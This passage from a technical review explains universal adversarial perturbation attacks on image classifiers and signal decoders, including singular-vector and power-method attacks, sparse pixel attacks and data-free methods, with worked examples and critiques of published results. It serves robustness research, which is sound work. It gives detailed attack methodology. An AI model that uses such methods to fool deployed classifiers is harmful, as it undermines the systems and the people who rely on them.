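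*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) shows why the top singular vector suits an attacker who may choose a different sign and size for each image. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image. Moving the image by τ along a unit vector v raises the loss by about τ(g·v). With a penalty of cτ²/2 on the move, the best τ is (g·v)/c, and the gain is (g·v)²/(2c). The best v therefore maximizes the sum of (g·v)² over all images, which makes it the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients. If τ has to be the same for every image, the total gain is τ times the sum of g·v, and the best v points along the average gradient. The same difference appears in the example of four short vectors above.

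In practice, using the same sign for every image lowered the fooling rate only slightly. Choi and Farnia computed the top singular vector of the gradients on training images, without scaling the gradients to unit length, and allowed perturbations of 10% of the average image norm. When they adjusted the size for each image, the fooling rate on six ImageNet networks was between 90.0% and 96.7%. When they added the vector with the same sign and size to every image, it was between 87.2% and 93.6%, at most 3.7 points lower on any network. If half of the images had needed the opposite sign, the rate would have dropped by about half. Either most gradients have the same sign along this vector or, at this size, images cross a boundary whichever way they are moved along it. The shared directions of positive curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described would produce the second effect.

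Gradient ascent on a single shared perturbation reached fooling rates of only 56.3–79.8% on the same networks, but this is a weak baseline. The highest rate was for VGG-19, and the 2016 algorithm had fooled a network of that design on 84.5% of unseen images with a perturbation of 4% of the image norm.

It is harder to explain why Choi and Farnia's singular vectors fool so many more images than those of Kamath and colleagues, whose largest perturbations were not much shorter. Scaling may be one reason. The gradient of the usual training loss is small for images that a network classifies correctly with confidence, so without scaling, the uncertain and misclassified images dominate the decomposition. Choi and Farnia also trained or chose their networks differently, and neither paper tests the two versions side by side. The number of images is probably not the reason, since 1,024 worked no better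 than 64.

### The same idea in radio and channel decoding

Researchers attacking radio-signal networks had the idea earlier. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) stacks per-signal attacks in a matrix and uses the first principal component as a universal direction. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) does the same with attacks that account for the transmission channel, and proposes an autoencoder as an alternative. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (2021) combines the first principal direction with FGSM to limit the perturbation's largest entry.

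The most recent use is by Lei and colleagues, who attack channel decoders, networks that recover a transmitted codeword (a string of bits with built-in redundancy) from a noisy signal. Because decoders contain steps with no useful gradient, they first smooth the loss by averaging it over small random shifts of the signal. They then take the top eigenvector of the average outer product of the loss gradients, again without scaling the gradients to unit length. For comparison, they run gradient ascent on one shared perturbation.

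The table shows their results for CrossMPT, a transformer-based decoder, at the highest signal-to-noise ratio they tested. Each number is how many codewords the decoder handles per failure, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Code (length, message bits) | No attack | Random vector | Gradient ascent | Top eigenvector | Separate attack per signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar (64, 48) | 4,800 | 2,800 | 570 | 240 | 32 |
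| Polar (128, 64) | 10,000 | 4,500 | 570 | 190 | 19 |
| LDPC (49, 24) | 50,000 | 9,800 | 640 | 340 | 26 |
| LDPC (121, 60) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 510 | 190 | 30 |

Here the eigenvector caused two to three times as many failures as gradient ascent. It was stronger in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level, although the difference was small on noisier channels. Both methods search the same set of perturbations, so gradient ascent, which used 50 batches of signals, probably stopped before reaching the best one.

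However, these effects are too large for the stated limit on the perturbation, which is 0.1% of the received signal's length. For the LDPC (49, 24) code at this signal-to-noise ratio, the channel noise is about 450 times as long as that. Adding a fixed vector to the signal is equivalent to shifting the mean of the noise by that vector. If the noise is normally distributed, such a small shift can make an event that happens once in 50,000 signals at most about 7% more frequent, whatever the decoder. Raising that rate to one in 340 would take a perturbation of at least 9% of the signal's length. The perturbations must therefore have been far longer than stated, or the failure counts are wrong. The eigenvector's advantage over gradient ascent is meaningful only if both perturbations had the same true length.

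## How do singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian fool a network?

Singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian fool a network because, to first order, they change that layer's output more than any other perturbation of the same size. This changes the predicted label on up to 60% of images. Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets proposed the attack in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. It needs only a few dozen images and doesn't use labels or decision boundaries. It was weaker in later tests on other networks. A sparse variant from 2024 has much higher fooling rates, but it changes a few pixels by very large amounts.

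### The objective

A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the final scores. Write f(x) for the list of numbers that one chosen layer outputs for the image x. Its Jacobian J(x) has one row per output and one column per input number, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. For a small perturbation ε,

f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ J(x)ε.

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for a single ε that makes the right-hand side large for many images at once. For a batch of images x₁, …, x_b, they maximize

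‖J(x₁)ε‖_q^q + … + ‖J(x_b)ε‖_q^q, subject to ‖ε‖_p = L.

The q-th power of a q-norm is a sum over entries, so this total equals ‖Aε‖_q^q, where A is the b Jacobians stacked vertically. The solution for L = 1 is the (p,q)-singular vector of A, and the resulting value of ‖Aε‖_q is the (p,q)-singular value. For p = q = 2 these are the ordinary first singular vector and value. Doubling ε doubles Aε, so an attacker can solve the problem once and rescale the answer to any size. The objective is the same for ε and −ε, so the sign is again undetermined.

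They set p = ∞, which limits the change to each colour value. In most experiments they set q = 10 as a smooth substitute for q = ∞. A large q gives more weight to big changes in a few outputs, while q = 1 adds up the changes in all of them.

The gradient-based attacks of the previous section are a special case of this method. If the "layer" is a single number, the training loss, then each image's Jacobian has one row, the loss gradient. With p = q = 2, the attack is the leading right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are these gradients. Choi and Farnia computed this vector for images, and Lei and colleagues computed it for channel decoders.

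### The power method

Khrulkov and Oseledets solve the problem with a method that David Boyd developed in 1974. Let ψ_r be the function that replaces each entry y of a vector by sign(y)|y|^(r−1), and let p′ be the number with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. Each round computes ψ_p′(Aᵀψ_q(Aε)) and scales the result to a p-norm of 1. For p = ∞, p′ is 1 and ψ₁ is just the sign, so the round becomes

ε ← sign(Aᵀψ_q(Aε)).

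Apart from exact zeros, every entry of the result is 1 or −1, so the perturbation uses the full allowance at every pixel.

The objective never falls from one round to the next. Up to a constant factor, Aᵀψ_q(Aε) is the gradient of ‖Aε‖_q^q. The new vector is the sign of this gradient, which has the largest inner product with the gradient among all vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The tangent to the objective at the current ε is therefore at least as high at the new vector as at ε. Because the objective is convex, it never lies below its tangent, so it can't be lower at the new vector. The method may still stop at a vector that isn't the best one.

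A 3×2 matrix, with three outputs and two pixels, is enough to watch it run:

```
4   2
2  −2
1  −1
```

Start from ε = (1, 0), so that Aε = (4, 2, 1).

| | q = 2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ_q(Aε) | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Aᵀψ_q(Aε) | (21, 3) | (7, −1) |
| ε after round 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Aε | (6, 0, 0) | (2, 4, 2) |
| Aᵀψ_q(Aε) | (24, 12) | (7, −1) |
| ε after round 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
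| ‖Aε‖_q at the start and the end | 4.6, 6 | 7, 8 |

With q = 2, the method settles on the perturbation that changes one output by 6, and with q = 1, on the one that changes all three outputs by smaller amounts. But the q = 2 version gets stuck if it starts at (1, −1). Aᵀψ_q(Aε) is then (18, −6), so ε doesn't change and the value stays at 4.9, although (1, 1) reaches 6.

The ordinary singular vector of this matrix is about (0.97, 0.23). Scaled so that its larger entry is 1, it changes the output by only 4.8, because it leaves most of the change allowed in the second pixel unused. An attacker with a limit per pixel should therefore prefer p = ∞ to the ordinary decomposition.

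### Thirty terabytes that nobody stores

The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, and the input has 150,528 numbers. For 64 images, the stacked matrix A has about 51 million rows and 7.7 trillion entries, which would take about 30 terabytes to store. The power method doesn't need the individual entries, only the products Aε and Aᵀy, and the automatic differentiation software used to train networks can compute both.

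For one image, J(x)ᵀy is the gradient of the number y·f(x) with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes it.

To compute the other product, J(x)ε, the software takes the inner product of the backward pass's result with ε and differentiates it with respect to y. This works because (J(x)ᵀy)·ε equals y·(J(x)ε), whose gradient with respect to y is J(x)ε. In the small example with ε = (1, 0) and y = (a, b, c), the backward pass gives Aᵀy = (4a + 2b + c, 2a − 2b − c). Its inner product with ε is 4a + 2b + c, and the derivatives with respect to a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1, the entries of Aε. For a batch, the attacker computes both products for each image, then stacks the vectors J(x)ε and sums the vectors J(x)ᵀy.

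Khrulkov and Oseledets measured 0.06 seconds per image per round for the second pooling layer of VGG-19 on one Tesla K80 graphics card. With 32 images and 30 rounds, the computation takes about a minute, excluding the one-time construction of the derivative functions. On the same hardware, the 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images, and its perturbation fooled the network on only about 20% of images.

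### From Jacobian rows to boundary normals

When the chosen layer is the output layer, row k of the Jacobian is the gradient of the score f_k. The boundary between classes i and j is the set where f_i = f_j. At each point on it, the boundary is perpendicular to ∇f_i − ∇f_j, which is row i minus row j of the Jacobian at that point. DeepFool uses the same difference. Each column of the normal matrix N is therefore a rescaled difference of two rows of an output Jacobian.

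The top singular vector of the output Jacobian can still be perpendicular to the normals. Suppose the rows for two classes are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The top singular vector is (1, 0), and a unit step along it raises both scores by 10, so the label never changes. The difference of the rows is (0, 2), so the normal is (0, 1). Subtracting the average row leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose top singular vector is the normal. With more classes, the centred matrix with q = 2 weights the boundary between each pair of classes by the squared length of their gradient difference. N includes only the nearest boundary of each image and gives every image the same weight.

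For a hidden layer, the chain rule gives the difference between scores i and j the gradient J(x)ᵀu, where J(x) is now the hidden layer's Jacobian and u holds the derivatives of the score difference with respect to the hidden outputs. To change the label, an attacker needs u·(J(x)ε) to be large. Khrulkov and Oseledets leave u out and make J(x)ε large in any direction. In the small example, ε = (1, 1) changes the outputs by (6, 0, 0) and ε = (1, −1) changes them by (2, 4, 2). If u = (1, 0, 0), the later layers respond only to the first output, so the first perturbation changes the score difference by 6 and the second changes it by 2. If u = (0, 1, 1), the first perturbation leaves the score difference unchanged and the second changes it by 6.

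Boundary normals are still combinations of the rows of the hidden Jacobian, but this barely constrains them when the layer is early and has more outputs than the image has pixels. The attack relies instead on the assumption that a large disturbance early in the network will change the network's label. Khrulkov and Oseledets present this as a reasonable guess and test it by experiment.

One of their observations fits an attack that doesn't aim at any boundary. For an image on VGG-19, they plotted the five highest class probabilities against the size of the perturbation. The top probability fell until it roughly equalled the next one. In some cases where the label didn't change, the top probability had also dropped sharply. An image with two equal top probabilities is on a decision boundary by definition, so the plot suggests that at least this image moved toward a boundary, although they suggest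 that the low probabilities may mean that images have moved away from it.

### The fast gradient sign method as a special case

FGSM is what the attack becomes with one image and the training loss in place of the layer. The Jacobian is then the single row g = ∇l, and the attacker maximizes |g·ε|. For g = (3, −1), the best choice depends on p:

- with p = ∞, it is (1, −1), which raises the loss by 4 to first order;
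- with p = 2, it is g divided by its length, or (0.95, −0.32), which raises it by 3.2;
- with p = 1, it is (1, 0), which raises it by 3.

For p = ∞, the answer is sign(g), the direction FGSM uses. Khrulkov and Oseledets write p = 1 at this point in their paper, but this must be a slip, since p = 1 would put the whole perturbation into one colour value. The value of q doesn't matter, because g·ε is a single number. The power method finds sign(g) or its negative in one round, depending on the starting vector, whereas FGSM always takes the sign that raises the loss.

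With several images and q = 1, each round reverses the gradients that have a negative inner product with the current ε, adds up all the gradients and takes the sign of the sum. This gives a universal version of FGSM for an attacker who may choose the sign of ε separately for each image.

### The experiments of 2017

Khrulkov and Oseledets attacked VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 with p = ∞, q = 10 and the usual perturbation limit of 10 out of 255. They computed every perturbation from the same 64 images and measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They report results for four layers per network, listed in order from the input for the two VGG networks.

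| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% |
| | block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% |
| | block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% |
| | block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| | block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| | block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| | block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 60 | 44% |
| | res3c_branch2a | 19 | 35% |
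| | bn5a_branch2c | 139 | 34% |
| | activation_8 | 16 | 34% |

The number of images has little effect on the fooling rate. On the second pooling layer of VGG-19 (block2_pool), 16 images gave a rate of 56%. In a comparison with q = 5 on the same layer, the rate levelled off at about 63%. Drawing a new batch in every round of the power method made almost no difference. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the 2016 algorithm needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%, but that figure comes from the 2016 group's experiment on GoogLeNet, not VGG-19.

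The singular-vector method needs fewer images, but it fools networks less often than methods that use more. With 10,000 images, the 2016 algorithm fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on about 78% of unseen images at the same limit. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained shared perturbations by gradient descent on 20,000 images. Their best loss function achieved fooling rates of 97% on VGG-16, 96% on VGG-19 and 95% on ResNet-50.

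Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack may hit a ceiling because it disturbs only one layer at a time. Using more images doesn't improve their result, and attacking hidden layers doesn't by itself explain the limit. Weng and colleagues tested a loss that rewards large activations in all convolutional layers together, and it reached 96% on both VGG networks and 78% on ResNet-50.

They also varied q between 1 and 10 for the second pooling layer of VGG-19. The fooling rate rose with q and peaked at about q = 5. They attribute the peak to q = 5 approximating q = ∞ well enough while making the optimization smoother than q = 10 does. Larger values of q also gave clearer edge-like patterns.

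### Do larger singular values mean higher fooling rates?

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the largest singular value could measure a network's robustness, and that training could penalize the size of the Jacobian. They concede that a layer with a higher singular value need not have a higher fooling rate. Their results show no relation between the two within a network. In both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest of the four singular values has the highest fooling rate. In ResNet50, the layer with the largest singular value ties for the lowest fooling rate.

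They claim that singular values are generally larger in VGG-19 than in VGG-16, and larger in VGG-16 than in ResNet50, roughly in line with the best fooling rates of 60%, 52% and 44%. They base this on a plot of all the layers, but in the table VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 at all four layers, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. ResNet50 does have much smaller singular values and the lowest fooling rate, but that is one comparison between two kinds of network.

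A more basic reason to expect no relation is that a hidden layer's singular value can change without any change in the network's predictions. Most layers in a VGG network end in ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged. If someone multiplies one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the network gives exactly the same scores for every image. The singular value at the first of these layers becomes ten times as large, but the singular vector and its fooling rate stay the same. So the singular value can't measure robustness unless one first corrects for the scale of the layer's outputs.

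### Tests on other networks

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran the 2017 attack on nine networks as a baseline for their own method. They used 256 images and chose the layer and q for each network by testing on 5,000 others. The attack still fooled the networks on only 13% (EfficientNetB3) to 50% (ResNet101) of images. Two vision transformers, DeiT and ViT, had rates of 31% and 26%.

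The linear approximation doesn't cause the weakness. Kuvshinova and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the actual change in a hidden layer, which doesn't require a Jacobian. The linear version did better on eight of the nine networks, all but ViT, although they ran gradient ascent on the layers that suited their sparse attack, not the layers where gradient ascent works best.

The best q varied between 1 and 5 from network to network, so the 2017 finding that larger values work better didn't hold in general. Layers near the input were again the best targets. In the 2017 results, the best layer for each network was near the input, but the fooling rate didn't fall steadily with depth. In both VGG networks, it was lowest at block3_conv1, one layer after the best.

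The singular-vector attack did even worse in a comparison by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, which covered 16 versions of universal attacks on a standard ResNet-50. It cut the accuracy from 76.1% to 64.3%. Of the other 15, 14 cut it further, and the 2016 algorithm cut it to 13.7%. If the perturbation corrected few wrong labels, the 12-point loss means a fooling rate of at most about 36%, even if all the images that were already misclassified changed label. That is less than the 44% reported in 2017, perhaps because of a different layer or different settings.

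The same attack lowered accuracy by only 6 to 9 points on seven networks of the same design that had learned their features without labels. Çağatan and colleagues report an accuracy of exactly 0.10% under this attack for each of four vision transformers, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Getting the same value for all four looks more like a computational fault than a strong attack, especially as Kuvshinova and colleagues fooled their two transformers on less than a third of images.

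### Changing one pixel in twenty

Kuvshinova and colleagues add a constraint to the 2017 objective that at most k entries of ε can be nonzero. Finding the best such vector is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. They use truncated power iteration, which changes one step of the power method. After computing d = Aᵀψ_q(Aε), it keeps only the k entries of d with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and then takes the signs. For fixed d and p = ∞, this choice maximizes d·ε because each kept entry contributes its absolute value.

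Truncated iteration easily gets stuck, so they start with a large k and reduce it gradually. For the small matrix, with k = 1, q = 2 and the start ε = (0, 1), d is (3, 9), so the method keeps the second pixel and stays there with a value of 3. If the first round allows two pixels instead, ε becomes (1, 1) and the next d is (24, 12). Reducing k to 1 then keeps the first pixel, with a value of 4.6, the largest value possible with one pixel.

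They set k so that the perturbation changes 5% of the pixels, about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 image, and computed the perturbation from 256 images. The table gives the fooling rates on the remaining validation images, next to those of the dense 2017 attack and of gradient ascent on the loss with one shared perturbation.

| Network | Sparse, 5% of pixels | Dense singular vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
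| DenseNet161 | 89% | 34% | 16% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37% | 34% | 16% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| InceptionV3 | 85% | 28% | 13% |
| ResNet101 | 95% | 50% | 17% |
| ResNet152 | 95% | 36% | 15% |
| WideResNet101 | 94% | 36% | 15% |
| DeiT | 43% | 31% | 19% |
| ViT | 53% | 26% | 17% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the dense attacks could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255, while the sparse one could change its pixels by up to the full range. Changing all three colours of 2,500 pixels by 255 gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of about 22,000 before the program clips the image to valid colours, compared with about 3,900 for a dense perturbation at its limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues expected even a random vector with a 2-norm of about 22,000 to change the label CaffeNet gives a typical image.

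So part of the sparse attack's success may come from size alone. The comparison lacks a control with the same number of randomly chosen pixels set to extreme values, which would settle the question. The transfer results also suggest this explanation for ResNets. The sparse perturbation computed for ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98% of images, more than the one computed for ResNet101 itself, as we would expect if most patterns of scattered extreme pixels fooled this network.

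A fairer comparison is the number of pixels that the sparse attack must change to fool a network as often as the dense one. It needed 0.27% of pixels for ResNet152, 0.37% for ResNet101, 0.50% for DenseNet161 and 0.56% for InceptionV3. For ResNet152 that is about 135 pixels. Fully changing all their colours gives a 2-norm of about 5,100 before clipping, which is fairly close to that of the dense perturbation. The journal version (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) puts this result first, stated as less than 1% of pixels.

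For all nine networks, the sparse attack worked best with q = 1, the opposite of what Khrulkov and Oseledets had found for the dense attack on VGG-19. With q = 1, the chosen pixels were also more evenly spread over the image. This fits the attack's objective, which for q = 1 is to maximize the total change over all outputs. Each output of an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, so changing many outputs requires spreading the pixels out. Single pixels worked better than blocks for six of the networks, while the three ResNets were slightly more vulnerable to 4-by-4 blocks. On ViT, such blocks reduced the fooling rate from 53% to 15%.

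Khrulkov and Oseledets needed about a minute to compute one perturbation, but the search for the best settings of the sparse attack took 765 hours of GPU time for the nine networks.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is an obvious defence against isolated extreme pixels. Kuvshinova and colleagues tried it on three networks. A 3×3 filter lowered the fooling rate from 37% to 17% on EfficientNetB0 and from 15% to 9% on EfficientNetB3. Wider filters raised the rate again, to 82% for EfficientNetB0 at 15×15, because they blur the image so much that the network changes its label. On DenseNet161, the 3×3 filter raised the rate from 89% to 95%, and no filter size brought it below 79%.

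## Can a universal perturbation be made without any images?

An attacker who has the network but no images can compute a universal perturbation that works nearly as well as one computed from 10,000 images. The best method of this kind fools five convolutional networks on 90% of unseen photographs on average, while a strong method that uses images reaches 96%, both with an ∞-norm of 10 out of 255. Most of these methods search for a perturbation that activates the network's hidden layers as strongly as possible, without using labels or boundaries. They are usually called "data-free", though several use photographs to choose settings or decide when to stop.

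### Fast Feature Fool

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, fed the perturbation δ to the network on its own, as if it were an image, and raised the activations of all the convolutional layers at once. A layer's activations are its outputs after the ReLU, so they are never negative. If m_i(δ) is the mean activation of layer i, the loss is

−log( m₁(δ) · m₂(δ) · … · m_K(δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 10.

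The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling the mean activation of any layer lowers the loss by the same amount, whether that layer's activations are large or small. A sum of the raw means would depend mostly on the layers with the largest activations, and it gave weaker perturbations. The perturbation is meant to create spurious activity in each layer that causes errors in the next, until the network can no longer recognize the photograph.

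The optimization has five steps.

1. Start with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ to the network, compute the loss and take one gradient step on δ. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Clip every value of δ to between −10 and 10.
4. Every 300 rounds, halve δ.
5. Stop when the loss levels off or the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks.

The halving is necessary because most values soon reach −10 or 10, and clipping then cancels any further step outward. Halving the values keeps the pattern but lets later steps change it in either direction. For GoogLeNet, the computation took about two minutes, while the 2016 algorithm took nearly four hours.

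### GD-UAP at three levels of knowledge

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the mean activation with the 2-norm of the activations, which gives more weight to the largest ones. Their method, GD-UAP, also halves δ only when the number of its values at the limit has stopped growing. To decide when to stop, they measured the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection.

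GD-UAP can also use partial knowledge of the images. An attacker who knows only their mean and range draws Gaussian noise d with that mean and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The attacker then maximizes the activations at d + δ instead of δ. An attacker with some training photographs uses them in place of d.

The table shows fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set for perturbations with an ∞-norm of 10. The rates for the 2016 algorithm are the ones Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published, because the GD-UAP paper lists that algorithm's rates for GoogLeNet and the VGG networks in the wrong rows.

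| Network | Random vector | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no images | GD-UAP, mean and range | GD-UAP, photographs | 2016 algorithm, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 13% | 81% | 85% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| VGG-F | 13% | 82% | 86% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 10% | 56% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 79% |
| VGG-16 | 9% | 47% | 45% | 63% | 78% | 78% |
| VGG-19 | 8% | 44% | 41% | 65% | 76% | 78% |
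| ResNet-152 | 9% | – | 30% | 37% | 67% | 84% |

Without images, GD-UAP does almost as well as the 2016 algorithm on the two shallowest networks and much worse on the deepest. Its average fooling rate over the six networks rises by about 12 points when it is given the mean and range of the data, and by about 24 when it is given photographs.

Mopuri and colleagues also ran the 2016 algorithm with 500 to 10,000 photographs, and its fooling rate fell steeply as the number shrank. The 2016 group's own fooling rate for GoogLeNet with 500 photographs is only about half of what GD-UAP reaches with none. When Mopuri and colleagues gave the 2016 algorithm Gaussian noise instead of photographs, it fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, no more than a random vector does. GD-UAP reached 71% with the same noise. When given noise, the 2016 algorithm uses the boundaries near the noise, which need not resemble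 those near photographs.

The GD-UAP loss does not use class labels, so it also works on networks that don't classify whole images. For segmentation networks, which label every pixel, Mopuri and colleagues measured how much overlap was lost between the outputs with and without the perturbation. FCN-Alex, a shallow network, lost 80% without images and 87% with the mean and range, compared with 14% for a random vector. A deeper network based on ResNet-101 lost 37%, 36% and 9%, respectively.

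They also attacked depth-estimation networks, which predict how far away each pixel of a street scene is. The ResNet-50 version predicts 83% of pixels to within a standard tolerance. GD-UAP cut this to 69% without images and to 46% with the mean and range, which is worse than predicting the average training depth for each pixel (64%). With photographs, it left 71% of pixels within the tolerance but made the squared error nine times as large as on clean images. The perturbation made with photographs therefore pushed fewer pixels outside the tolerance but distorted them far more.

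### Artificial images and unrelated photographs

An attacker without photographs can make substitutes from the network itself. These substitutes, called class impressions, are synthesized by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the network's score for one class. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a method, published by Mopuri and two co-authors in 2018, that uses class impressions to train a second network, which generates the perturbation. The method fools ResNet-152 on 61% of images, compared with 37% for GD-UAP with the mean and range. Averaged over five networks, the rates are 74% and 65%.

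These comparisons come from *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), in which Zhang, Benz and colleagues object that the attacker first has to optimize a large number of class impressions. They used artificial jigsaw patterns instead, which are locally smooth and mix coarse and fine detail, as photographs do, and which a program can draw as needed. Their loss is the cosine between the network's output vectors with and without the perturbation, so it needs no labels. The average fooling rate on the five networks was 84%. With the same loss, the rate was 61% when uniform noise replaced the jigsaws, 68% with Gaussian noise and 94% with real ImageNet photographs.

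Unrelated photographs are another substitute. Mopuri and Garg gave the 2016 algorithm scene photographs from Places-205 to attack networks trained on ImageNet. Its fooling rate fell from 93% to 73% on CaffeNet and from 79% to 28% on GoogLeNet. They concluded that the algorithm depends on the images a network was trained on. But a 2020 study showed that the drop came from a weakness in the algorithm, not from using unrelated photographs.

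### The perturbation outweighs the image

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked whether the image or the perturbation determines the network's output when the two are added. They fed the image, the perturbation and their sum to the network separately and recorded all 1,000 class scores for each. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the output for the sum and the output for each part. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two score vectors after subtracting each vector's average.

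They first tested the measure on VGG-19 with 1,000 pairs of photographs, adding the two photographs of each pair. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these, that photograph was the one whose output correlated more strongly with the output for the sum. The stronger correlation averaged 0.74 and the weaker 0.27.

With the measure in hand, they took one photograph and added different things to it.

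- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range left the correlation between the photograph and the sum at 0.91.
- A universal perturbation trained to make the network answer "sea lion" brought that correlation close to zero. The output for the sum correlated much more strongly with the output for the perturbation.
- A universal perturbation with no chosen class also outweighed the photograph, but by less.
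- An attack computed for this photograph alone changed the label, but its output correlated only weakly with that of the sum, and the photograph still dominated.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that images act like noise on them. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second. Suppose there are three classes, the scores are (3, 0, 0) for an image and (0, 9, 0) for a perturbation, and the network simply adds them, giving (3, 9, 0). The correlation of the sum is 0.94 with the perturbation and −0.19 with the image. The sum still includes the image's full contribution, but the perturbation's is three times as large. A near-zero correlation with the image therefore shows that the perturbation outweighs the image, but doesn't show that the network has stopped recognizing it.

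Their attack follows from the idea that images are only a background. Let C_i be the score of class i and t the target class. For an image x, the loss is

max( max_{i≠t} C_i(x+v) − C_t(x+v), −κ ),

which falls until the target leads every other class by κ. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 32 random photographs, averaged the gradient of the loss, updated v and brought it back within the limit. They let the gradient act only on the target's score, because otherwise the optimization would also spend effort on lowering the others.

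The choice of photographs made little difference. For ResNet-152, averaged over eight target classes, the fooling rate was 81% with ImageNet photographs, 80% and 79% with two collections of everyday objects, and 78% with scenes. Between 62% and 66% of images received the target label. On GoogLeNet, this attack reached 76% with scenes, compared with 28% for the 2016 algorithm. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the background has to look somewhat like a photograph.

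The 2021 study found the same dominance in perturbations with no chosen class. One such perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images and caused it to label 90.1% of all images "brain coral". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Zhang and colleagues objected that random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels caused only 0.1% of images to be labelled "brain coral". The dominant label also changed when they trained the perturbation on photographs of a single, different class. They found that the classes with the highest scores for the perturbation alone were almost exactly those with the highest average scores for the perturbed images. The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the photograph in the first few layers, but closer to its response to the perturbation in most later layers.

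The image still has some influence on whether a perturbation changes its label. Two perturbations computed separately on VGG-16 left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels, and 1,028 images were in both groups. If resistance were random, about 34 would have been in both. The resistant images tended to have strong edges or repetitive patterns.

### Activations at zero and singular vectors at photographs

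Raising a layer's activations at the perturbation alone sounds like the attack through the stacked Jacobian, but it solves a different problem. Let h(x) be the output of one layer and J(x) its Jacobian at x. For a small δ,

h(δ) ≈ h(0) + J(0)δ, but h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ.

GD-UAP without images makes the norm of the left-hand expression large. The attack in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* makes the norm of J(x)δ large for many photographs x.

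The two Jacobians can differ completely, because a ReLU unit that is on at zero may be off at an image. For example, a layer could have two inputs z₁ and z₂ and two outputs, max(0, 3z₁ + 1) and max(0, 4z₂ − 10). At zero, only the first output is on, so a data-free attacker limited to a perturbation of length 1 chooses (1, 0), which raises that output from 1 to 4. At the image (−5, 20), only the second output is on, and adding (1, 0) changes nothing. The top singular vector of J(x) is (0, 1), and adding it raises the second output by 4.

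Even if the Jacobian J is the same everywhere, h(0) can change which perturbation GD-UAP chooses. Suppose J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and h(0) = (0, 10). The top singular vector (1, 0) changes the output by 3 but raises its length only from 10 to 10.4. The perturbation (0, 1) changes the output by 1 but raises its length to 11, so GD-UAP would choose it. The term h(0) also determines the sign of the perturbation, because (0, −1) would shorten the output to 9. The singular-vector attack leaves the sign open.

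This explains why a little knowledge of the images helps so much. Gaussian noise with the right mean and range moves the expansion from zero to points with realistic pixel values, and photographs move it to real images. On VGG-16, GD-UAP's fooling rate rises from 45% with neither to 63% with the noise and 78% with photographs. The 2021 results with noise, jigsaws and photographs show the same order with a different loss.

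Mopuri and colleagues compared the two sides on VGG-16, using the output of the last convolutional layer. The change that δ caused at an image differed in length from the output for δ alone, but the two lengths were strongly correlated. They concluded that the network may not be locally linear. Their test can't show this, because local linearity means that the change is close to J(x)δ, which can differ from h(δ). The two-output layer above is exactly linear around zero and around the image, yet for δ = (1, 0) the two lengths are 4 and 0. The correlation is a better argument for their method, although it comes from one optimization run, in which both lengths probably tend to rise.

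### Do the shared directions come from the weights?
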